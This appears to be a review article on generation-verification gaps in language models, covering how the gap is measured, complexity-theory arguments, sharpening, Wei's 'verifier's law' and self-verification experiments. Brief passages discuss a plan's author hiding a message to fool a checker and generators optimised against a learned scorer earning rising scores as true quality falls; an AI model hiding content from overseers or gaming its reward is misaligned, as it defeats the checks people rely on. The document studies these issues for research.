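# Measured generation-verification gaps in language models: whether answers are easier to check than to produce

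## What a generation-verification gap is and how it is measured

A generation-verification gap exists when a language model, or a person, judges answers more reliably than the model produces them. For example, a model has to produce an answer when asked "What is the capital of France?" but only has to judge one when asked "Is Paris the capital of France?" It may get the second question right and the first wrong, much as a person may recognise a name on a list without being able to recall it. The France example comes from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which studies factual knowledge. Other researchers look for the same gap in arithmetic, logic puzzles and program code.

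Developers already rely on the generation-verification gap when they sample many answers to a hard question and keep one that passes a check, or when they train a model on only those of its answers that it has approved. Both methods help only if the check adds information beyond the answers themselves. Some plans for supervising AI systems rely on a related hope that people can check work they could not have done themselves. The size of the gap, and whether it grows as models improve, depend to a surprising degree on how it is measured.

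The model that produces a candidate answer is the generator (many papers say "solver"). The verifier judges that answer without seeing an answer key, and may be the same model under a different prompt, another model, a person or a program. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or to reason. Post-training changes both how a model answers and how it checks, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore ran their main experiments on base models only. They note that the post-training of some models, such as Llama 3.1, already includes a round of self-improvement, and their results on instruction-tuned models were noisier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, include both kinds but count the base and post-trained versions of a model as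 separate families.

A verifier can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. The true acceptance rate (τ) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false acceptance rate (φ) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Most papers call these the true and false positive rates. The error detection rate is 1 − φ. Neither τ nor φ means much alone, since a verifier that accepts every answer has a perfect τ but detects no errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports both rates along with balanced accuracy, which is the average of τ and 1 − φ. A verifier that accepts every answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing achieves on average.

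The false acceptance rate also depends on where the wrong answers come from. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" much more easily than "The capital of France is London". A φ measured on one generator's mistakes may therefore not hold for another's.

### Three definitions

Song and colleagues define the gap by what filtering achieves. Let f be the generator, g the verifier and J(f) the generator's average score on a task, which is simply its accuracy when a right answer counts one and a wrong answer zero. The verifier scores the sampled answers to each question, and the experimenter discards the low-scoring ones or gives them less weight. Then

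gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering or reweighting by g) − J(f).

In the experiments, the generator wrote 128 answers to each question and the verifier judged each answer once. The judgment took one of several forms: the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", a score from one to ten or a yes-or-no verdict, each given after written reasoning, or a knock-out tournament between pairs of answers.

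This gap is an absolute quantity, and a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain one point at most. Its few remaining errors are also likely to be subtle ones. Song and colleagues therefore add a relative gap, which divides by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

The relative gap is calculated for each question, by dividing the gain by the room for improvement, and then averaged. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model Qwen-1.5 72B was right 74.6% of the time and gained 3.55 points when it filtered its answers by yes-or-no verdicts. Dividing 3.55 by the remaining 25.4 points gives 14%, but the relative gap in the paper is 21.8%. This is because a small gain on a question the model almost always gets right is a large fraction of the possible gain on that question,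 and every question counts equally. The gap and the relative gap can also differ in sign. When the 7B model of the same family kept only answers it had scored nine or higher, it had a gap of +0.70 points and a relative gap of −0.35%.

Lu and colleagues start from a procedure called rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. If this can go on for as long as necessary, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They define

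verifier gain = precision − generator accuracy,

and for a generator with accuracy p,

precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)φ).

One round of judgments is enough to estimate it, with no need to run the resampling. For a single question and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, verifier gain and the gap of Song and colleagues are the same number. A little algebra turns it into

gain = p(1 − p)(τ − φ) / (pτ + (1 − p)φ),

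which is positive exactly when τ exceeds φ, provided the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. So a verifier can be useful without being "better at checking than the generator is at answering" in any everyday sense. It only has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones.

The third definition makes the everyday comparison directly, and involves no filtering. Davidson and colleagues measure how often a model answers a factual question correctly, and separately how well it judges proposed answers:

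checking accuracy = (1 − α)τ + α(1 − φ),

where α is the share of proposals that are wrong. At α = 0.5 this is balanced accuracy. The gap is then checking accuracy minus answering accuracy. This suits their main concern, a user who consults a model as if it were a search engine and may either ask for a fact or ask whether some claim is true. It does not by itself tell a developer how much filtering would improve the model's answers.

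### What guessing contributes

A model with no knowledge of the subject scores 50% on yes-or-no questions by guessing at random, but close to zero on open questions that require a name or a number. Subtracting the second score from the first gives this model a gap of about 50 points.

Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from checking accuracy the score of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict, which is the larger of α and 1 − α. When users propose a wrong answer only one time in ten, a verifier that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time, so a useful one has to beat 90%. But their comparison of commercial models by size omits the correction, as they note, so a model that checks answers badly can still show a large gap. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 has the largest raw gap in the comparison, 0.39, even though it produced practically no correct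 answers (0.00) and judged proposals with a balanced accuracy of 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Subtracting 50 points from checking accuracy to correct for guessing still does not make it comparable with answering accuracy, because the corrected score cannot exceed 50 while answering accuracy can reach 100. A better baseline is a model that knows a share k of the facts, guesses at random when asked to check the rest, and never guesses an open answer correctly. It would get k of the open questions and k + (1 − k)/2 of the yes-or-no questions right, even though it can recognise only the facts it can produce.

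Some reported gaps disappear when compared with this benchmark. The largest GPT 5.4 model correctly answered 45% of questions about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Knowing 45% of the answers and guessing on the rest would give a checking accuracy of 72.5%, and the measured figure was 73%. For the largest Gemini 3 model, the benchmark is 82.5% and the measured figure was 83%. These averages are weak evidence of any real advantage in checking. The difference is larger for basketball games from around 2013, where GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its checking accuracy on those games was 84%, compared with the 75% expected from knowing half the answers and guessing on the rest.

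Measures based on filtering do not have this problem. A verifier that guesses at random accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so τ equals φ and the gain is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time on every question, and a verifier has a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.3. Of 1,000 answers, 400 are correct. The verifier accepts 360 of these and 180 of the 600 wrong answers. So 66.7% of the 540 accepted answers are correct, a gain of 26.7 percentage points over the generator alone.

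If the generator improves to 80% accuracy and the verifier's error rates stay the same, the verifier accepts 720 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so 92.3% of the accepted answers are correct. The gain falls to 12.3 points, but it rises from 44% to 62% of the room for improvement.

Assuming constant error rates is optimistic, because a stronger generator tends to make mistakes that are harder to spot. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, detected 68% of a weak generator's errors and 17% of a strong one's, so its false acceptance rates were 0.32 and 0.83. If φ rises to 0.83 in the example, the verifier accepts 166 of the 200 wrong answers, and the gain nearly disappears on either measure.

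| Generator accuracy | False acceptance rate | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain | Relative gain | Balanced accuracy minus generator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 66.7% | 26.7 points | 44% | 40 points |
| 80% | 0.30 | 92.3% | 12.3 points | 62% | 0 points |
| 80% | 0.83 | 81.3% | 1.3 points | 6% | −26.5 points |

The true acceptance rate is 0.9 in every row. The last column directly compares checking with answering. Its value in the second row is zero, even though filtering removes well over half of the errors.

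Whether the gap grows as models get better therefore depends on the measure. Between the first two rows, the gain falls and the relative gain rises even though the verifier is the same. Both changes follow from the formulas. With these error rates, the gain peaks when the generator is about 37% accurate and shrinks towards zero on either side, while the relative gain rises steadily with generator accuracy towards a ceiling of 1 − φ/τ, or 67%. A relative gap that grows with model size is therefore not enough evidence that larger models check better, since some of the growth may come from better answering. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On GSM8K with yes-or-no verdicts, the gap fell from 4.07 points for the 7B version of Qwen-1.5 to 3.55 for the 72B version, while the relative gap rose from 14% to 22%. It is safest to report generator accuracy and both acceptance rates,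 from which a reader can calculate the other measures.

Verifier gain also describes a limit that a finite number of attempts only approaches. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success when a system draws n answers to a question, submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ),

where s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. In the first row of the table s is 0.54. One draw succeeds 36% of the time, less than the generator's own 40%, because the verifier now and then throws out a correct answer and nothing replaces it. Three draws reach 60% and ten come within a tenth of a point of the 66.7% ceiling.

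Some papers use the same term for nearly the opposite quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as coverage (the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct) minus the success rate of the procedure that picks the final answer. With ten draws in the first row, coverage is 99.4% and success is 66.6%, so this gap would be about 33 points. A perfect verifier would reduce it to zero but would maximize the gap as Song and colleagues define it. From here on, the term means the rise in accuracy from filtering or reweighting, unless otherwise stated.

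### Pooling over questions

The worked example assumed that every question was equally hard, but real questions vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, 27% of the time on average. If it had a 27% chance on each problem, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The actual figure is 61% according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. When difficulty varies this much, computing precision separately for each question can give a different result from computing it once over all the answers.

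Pooling answers across problems can make a verifier look useful when it only separates easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a model generates 1,000 answers to each of two problems, and 90% are correct on the first problem and 10% on the second. The verifier accepts every answer to the first problem and 1% of the answers to the second, regardless of whether they are correct. It accepts 1,010 answers in total, of which 901 are correct. Pooled precision is therefore 89%, 39 points above the generator's accuracy of 50%, and balanced accuracy on the pooled answers is almost 90%. But if the generator resamples on each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, the accepted answer is still correct 90% of the time on the first problem and 10% of the time on the second, so average accuracy stays at 50%.

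Pooling also overstates the gain from a verifier that can tell right from wrong. With τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.3 on both problems, pooled precision is 75%, a gain of 25 points. Computed separately, precision is 96% on the first problem and 25% on the second, an average of 61%, so resampling gains 11 points. The pooled figure is too high because easy problems supply most of the accepted answers, whereas a user who poses both problems needs an answer to each.

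The definitions above differ on this point. Song and colleagues filter within each question and then average, as do Zhou and colleagues, who use the generator's ordinary accuracy for questions where the verifier rejects everything. Zhou and colleagues also partly protect their balanced accuracy by having the verifier judge four correct and four wrong answers per problem wherever the generator supplied enough of both, so that a verifier that responds only to the problem's difficulty scores 50%. Lu and colleagues compute precision from rates over a whole dataset, so such a verifier can still raise their measure, verifier gain. They tested verifier gain against real resampling, problem by problem, with 144 pairings of generator and verifier and up to ten attempts each. The correlation between predicted and observed gains was considerably stronger at ten attempts than at three. This supports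 using verifier gain to rank pairings, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the gain, because a measure that was too high by a similar proportion everywhere would correlate just as well.

The same problem arises in research on models' confidence in their own answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example much like the one above, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. One question has nine correct answers out of ten, all ten scored one, and another has one correct answer out of ten, all ten scored zero. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5, the same as chance, within each question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question and counting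 how often the right one has the higher confidence.

Pooling distorts some real measurements more than others. For one verifier on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 over all tasks together and 0.75 within tasks, so most of that verifier's measured skill came from telling right answers from wrong ones on the same task. The pooled number is still appropriate for some purposes. In the two-problem example, a system that answers only when its verifier approves would be right in 89% of the answers it gives, simply because it would stay silent on nearly every attempt at the hard problem.

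## What theory predicts about checking and producing

The formulas in the previous section take a verifier's error rates as given and don't explain why checking should be easier than answering. The usual explanation comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a school can schedule its lessons without clashes, a clash-free timetable is such a proof. It can be checked quickly, but finding it may take a long search. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes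 and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

Whether every problem in NP is also in P has been an open question since 1971, and most researchers expect the answer to be no (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). According to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, the question was still publicly unsettled on 28 November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic had just published proofs about a related problem.

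Proposing candidates and testing each one turns any verifier into a generator, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the gap between the two as the amount of search required. With an exact verifier, a model that is right once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts to find a correct answer. An approximate verifier is much less useful. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, only about 8% of the answers it accepts are correct, because wrong answers are so much more common. For half of them to be correct, it would have to accept no more than about 0.09% of wrong answers.

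The complexity argument also has little bearing on any particular model. It concerns how the best possible algorithm performs on the worst inputs as they grow without limit. Benchmark questions have a fixed size, and a language model is far from the best possible algorithm for most of them. Proving whether P equals NP would therefore not establish whether a given model has a gap.

### The halting counterexample

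A more basic limit is that NP is defined as the class of problems for which checking is easy, so the argument cannot show that checking is easy in general. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in a forum post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, with the following counterexample.

- The property: a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops running.
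- The production task: write a program that halts. One that prints a word and stops will do.
- The checking task: given any program, decide whether it halts. No algorithm can do this for every program.

Here production is trivial and checking is impossible.

Several commenters replied that this argument compares producing one program with checking all of them. Many individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program with no loops or recursion clearly halts. To these commenters, the relevant question is whether any particular programs are easier to write than to check. One added that a verifier who cannot tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for a clearer one.

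I think this reply succeeds against the halting example itself, since the impossibility result says nothing about any single program.

 

Sending unclear programs back to the generator keeps the false acceptance rate near zero but lowers the true acceptance rate. Almost all accepted answers are then correct, but the generator needs more attempts and may never succeed if it rarely writes clear programs.

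The reply does not cover every case, because some individual instances seem hard to check. Another commenter gives the example of a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but someone who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it is a semiprime. The producer knows the two primes and could give them to the checker as proof. Many such cases become easier to check when the producer must supply a proof with the answer.

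It does not help with claims that something is absent. Someone who finds a hidden message in a plan can easily show it, but there may be no short proof that a plan contains none. Checking is even harder if the plan's author is trying to fool the checker, because the check must then work on the cases most likely to defeat it. The commenters disagreed about what this implies for handing alignment research to AI systems.

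The difficulty of checking also depends on how many answers are acceptable. If a question has only one, anyone who can solve it can check a proposed answer by solving the question and comparing the results, so checking takes little more work than producing. This method fails when many answers are acceptable, because the checker's own solution may differ from an equally good one. For example, someone asked to write a program that halts can choose one that is easy to understand, but a checker has to handle any program it is given.

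The same pattern appears in an idealised model of language learning, in which a learner sees valid sentences from an unknown language and has a list of the languages it could be. For any countable list, the learner can generate new valid sentences with only a finite number of errors, a known result restated in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, 2026). Detecting another generator's invalid sentences is harder. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that it is as hard as identifying the language, which is impossible for many lists. But detection is always possible if the learner also sees invalid sentences labelled as invalid. If real models behave at all similarly, their ability to check should depend on whether they have seen labelled mistakes.

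*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a model's error rate when generating answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying answers as valid or invalid. A model that recognises only the answers it can already produce could still satisfy this bound, because guessing alone produces the same ratio. The baseline model from the previous section, which guesses whenever it does not know a fact, gets half as many yes-or-no questions wrong as open ones.

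### How one model could check better than it answers

When a model judges its own answers, it uses the same fixed weights to produce and to check them. Any advantage checking has over producing must come from differences between the two tasks, or from information the model receives only when it checks.

A verifier outputs a verdict, which is much shorter than most answers. A solution with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, is entirely correct only 37% of the time. A verifier has to consider the same steps, but they are already written down, so it can examine them in parallel. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It treats reasoning as a path through a graph whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose links are valid inferences. Checking a proposed path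 means looking up every link, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do in parallel. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, such a transformer cannot find a path in general. An ordinary program can check and find paths quickly, so this asymmetry does not depend on whether P equals NP.

However, the theorem covers only a fixed amount of computation, and a model that writes out its reasoning can build a path gradually over many passes. The advantage of checking also disappears if the answer comes without its steps, because checking it then requires solving the problem again, or if the same error leads the model both to make a false inference and to accept it.

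Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, list further advantages of checking over producing and illustrate them with a request for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts report 100 million from a draft, and a third reports 120 million from the final accounts. Comparing the attempts reveals a discrepancy that no single attempt would have shown, and the version history resolves it. All three attempts also give the figure in dollars, and only a specific check of the currency against the source file shows that it should be in euros.

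Their data show both how these mechanisms help and how they fail. They had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt professional tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each, and compared the claims in its answers:

- **Alternatives** help only when the attempts differ. Of 775 disputed claims, 74% had a correct version among the ten attempts, though the most common version was correct in only 47%. Of 917 claims on which all the attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. Choosing among the attempts gained 6.1 points over their average where the answers differed and 0.6 where they agreed.
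- **Attention to one claim** fails when the model picks the wrong claim. In about 70% of the shared errors that survived, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result while the mistake lay in a later step.
- **Tools** fail when the available evidence cannot settle the matter, or when the model does not know what to look for. A verifier with the same files and tools, but without the checking procedure and stored advice, achieved only about half the gain.

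The stored advice gives a separate advantage because it adds information from outside the model without changing its weights. Some of it came from people and some from graded failures on other tasks.

### Sharpening

A model can sometimes improve without tools or outside feedback, even though training on its own output cannot create information it lacked. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain that the model can draw out knowledge it already has by "sharpening", which means shifting probability towards responses it already rates highly. The rating can be a verdict the model gives when prompted, but their theory uses the probability the model assigns to the whole response. That probability is easy to calculate for a given response, whereas finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case.

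Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token, can miss a model's likeliest full response. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that full response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with A and never produces it. Sampling several responses and keeping the likeliest would usually find it, and training the model on responses kept this way teaches it to produce them directly.

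Sharpening helps only if the responses a model prefers are also better. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. If it draws two answers at a time and keeps one only when they match, the kept answer is right 73% of the time. If all its errors are the same wrong answer, the figure is 31%, worse than before. Requiring a match squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. The reinforcement learning version that Huang and colleagues analyse has the same form:

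new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. At β = 1 this is the square, and as β approaches zero all the probability moves to the likeliest response, whether it is right or wrong.

Huang and colleagues found that keeping the likeliest of 50 responses beat taking a single random one for every combination of seven models and six tasks they tested. It often, but not always, beat greedy decoding too. Drawing more responses sometimes made results worse, either because the model was so weak at the task that its probabilities were a poor guide, or because the likeliest responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Sharpening also fails if the preferred response is too rare to appear among the draws. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,000 draws to appear, and Huang and colleagues prove that, in the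 worst case, methods limited to sampling and scoring cannot avoid needing more draws as the preferred response gets rarer. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this for some families of models.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to training methods that reward a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers. These methods all sharpen the model's initial preferences, and in the paper's experiments performance rose and then fell. The account also predicts that successful training closes the gap, because a model that already produces the answers it rates highest gains nothing more from choosing among its answers.

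### Wei's "verifier's law"

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, turns the asymmetry into a prediction about which tasks AI will master. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
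2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked, and not just marked right or wrong.

Wei notes that checking is sometimes as hard as producing, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and testing the benefits of a diet of bison and broccoli would take years, far longer than proposing it. He also points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests for a program, can make checking easier.

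Despite its name, the law is a conjecture. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that these are easy to verify. But he also observes that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so the record includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can say that an unsolved task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. His narrower prediction, that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, is easier to test.

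Recent mathematics fits the conjecture. Basu and Sabin report that an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and software can check a formal proof step by step. Factoring meets the other four conditions but shows why the fifth matters, because a wrong pair of factors gives little indication of how to find the right one. Checking the parts of a solution may not be enough either. Maier describes a public project in which AI agents worked on P versus NP and a proof checker tested every claim. After about twenty hours, the agents had 457 verified lemmas but no sign that they were closer to an answer.

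Wei's list also omits resistance to gaming. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) includes it, requiring that a generator trained against the verifier be unable to earn systematic rewards for false claims. In a simulation of best-of-n selection, a verifier whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality still gave half the gain of a perfect one, even with 4,096 candidates. That loss is tolerable when the generator stays fixed, but when training optimises the generator against a fixed, learned scoring model, the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

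## A model checking its own work

In theory, a model could check answers better than it produces them, but only experiments can show whether actual models do. In the simplest experiment, a model answers a question and then judges its own answer. The first careful results were discouraging. Later results are more mixed and depend heavily on the model's training and on whether it can run tests.

### Early doubts

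In 2023 several papers reported that language models improved their answers by criticising and rewriting them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind the theory of sharpening) found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. The original experiments had used the key to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model revised only its wrong answers. With the key, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. A second guess at multiple-choice questions can raise a score considerably even if the model has learned nothing from its own criticism.

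Without the answer key, accuracy fell instead of rising. The researchers asked each model to answer, review its answer, and then answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. The losses were smaller with newer models and gentler prompts. GPT-4-Turbo lost half a percentage point on each test when the prompt just asked it to verify its answer and explain.

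These experiments test more than checking, because a model that revises its answer has to judge it and then write a better one. Asking a model to look for problems may also lead it to report problems that aren't there. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

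Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, looked at the judging and the rewriting separately. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains where a program can check any answer:

- the Game of 24, which asks for a sum that combines four numbers to make 24
- graph colouring, which asks for a colour for each point so that no two linked points match
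- Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to restack some blocks
- a version of Blocksworld with disguised vocabulary.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and used its own criticism to try again until it accepted a solution or ran out of rounds. In other runs, a program judged the solutions instead.

| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 judges and criticises | Program says only right or wrong | Program picks from 15 fresh attempts |
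|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received the same question each time, with no criticism and no memory of earlier attempts. It did about as well as when it was told which attempts had failed, so most of the benefit came from having a correct verdict on each attempt.

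On a separate set of proposed solutions, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It accepted 4% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so filtering by its verdicts would have lowered accuracy. In the Game of 24, however, it accepted 79% of correct solutions and only 10% of wrong ones. A filter with those rates would raise accuracy, yet the loop of criticism and revision solved two fewer puzzles than a single attempt did. A model's failure to correct itself is therefore weak evidence that it has no generation-verification gap.

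### Filtering instead of rewriting

Song and colleagues filtered each model's answers by its own judgments, without any rewriting. They tested base models from seven families (three generations each of Qwen and Llama, plus Yi-1.5), with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used 1,320 problems from GSM8K and 5,000 harder ones from MATH. Each model judged its 128 answers to a problem in the ways described earlier: by an immediate label (the probability it gave to the word "Correct"), by a verdict or a mark out of ten after a justification of up to 50 words, or by a tournament. The prompt included four worked examples.

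Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, because their gap was zero or negative with nearly every prompt. The full GSM8K results are more mixed. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model, which solved 11% of the problems, gained almost nothing, but the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points when it kept the answers it rated most likely to be correct for each problem. It lost 6.6 points when it kept every answer it rated above a fixed probability of 0.8. With written justifications, it gained less than one point. So this small model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but only one way of asking showed this.

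Immediate labels were erratic in larger models too. Under the same rule, Qwen-1.5 7B gained 7.2 points but the 14B model lost 2.0. Justified verdicts and marks were steadier and produced a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model. The next table shows the Qwen-1.5 family's results on GSM8K when each model kept only the answers it had marked at least eight out of ten.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
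|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 points | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 0.95 points | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.14 points | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.84 points | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.69 points | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.84 points | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.47 points | 15.0% |

The relative gap rises with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The absolute gap shows no such trend and stays close to two points from 4 billion parameters upwards.

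The relative gap rises partly because of the arithmetic effect of better answering described earlier. It also reflects better checking, since larger verifiers achieved larger gaps with the same generator. The straight line is based on little data. Most of the other families include only two to four model sizes, and the slope differs between families. Among post-trained models, the trend disappeared in two Qwen families and remained in Llama-2, where it was based on three models.

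The models graded their own work leniently. For every model whose scores the paper plots, the most common score was ten out of ten. When Qwen-1.5 models judged the same answers 64 times, the larger ones gave nearly the same verdict each time on most answers, so repeating the question would have added little. Combining two different checks helped more. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points from immediate labels and 2.8 from scores out of ten, but 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

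### Newer models gain less

A gain of two to eight points from a model's own judgment would be useful to a developer, but it was measured on base models that are now old. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models, including several trained to reason at length, on nine benchmarks. Two covered mathematics, four factual and everyday knowledge, and three were artificial puzzles: sudoku, matrix multiplication and a logic problem called 3SAT. For verification, they prompted the model to act as a teacher marking a student's answer, without telling it that the answer was its own.

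The main comparison covers 21 post-trained models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and "DeepSeek", which here means Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Self-verification gave smaller gains than verification by any other model, related or unrelated, and its gains were close to zero for Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

Models that solved more problems also judged their own answers more accurately, but they gained no more from checking than weaker models did. Part of the reason is that a model with fewer wrong answers has fewer errors to miss, so its verdicts can be more accurate even if it is no better at spotting errors. The stronger models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers.

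Reasoning training had the same effect. Lu and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The post-trained models solved more problems and rejected fewer of their own correct answers, but they also accepted more of their wrong ones. Verifier gain fell. Qwen3's accuracy rose by 35% on average, so part of the rise in false acceptance may be because stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot.

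The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues measured absolute gains, and the absolute gap that Song and colleagues measured did not grow with scale either. Song and colleagues also cut each answer off at 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192, which leaves a model room to reconsider as it answers. The older model families that Lu and colleagues tested, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, still gained something from checking themselves.

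### Checked already, or biased?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the newest models gain almost nothing from a separate check because they have already checked while answering. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 and DeepSeek are also the families that gained almost nothing from a separate check.

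The model in the earlier worked example answers correctly 40% of the time, and its checks accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose it now runs the check while it is still answering, and starts again whenever the check fails. Its final answers will be right 66.7% of the time, and the check will have accepted all the wrong ones that remain. If a separate check afterwards gives the same verdicts, it will accept every answer, so the false acceptance rate will be 100% and the gain will be zero. If the second check's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would raise accuracy to 85.7%. Song and colleagues observed repeated verdicts in larger models, which suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

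Checking while answering would explain both the high false acceptance rate and the missing gain, so the high rate alone does not show that models are biased towards their own work. Lu and colleagues think there is such a bias and that reasoning training strengthens it. Their main evidence is that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the verifier's own. But models that write similar solutions may also lack the same knowledge, so a verifier may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

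The phrase count is weak evidence too. It counts an answer as self-checked if "wait" or "mistake" appears anywhere in it, even if the model didn't test anything or catch an error. It also compares only four model families, which differ in many other ways.

Better evidence would come from preventing the model from checking its work while it answers. An experimenter could have the same model answer with and without room to reconsider, then run the same separate check on both sets of answers. If the separate check gained little because the model had already checked its work while answering, the gain should be larger for answers written without room to reconsider. If the model simply favours its own reasoning, the gain should stay small even for those answers.

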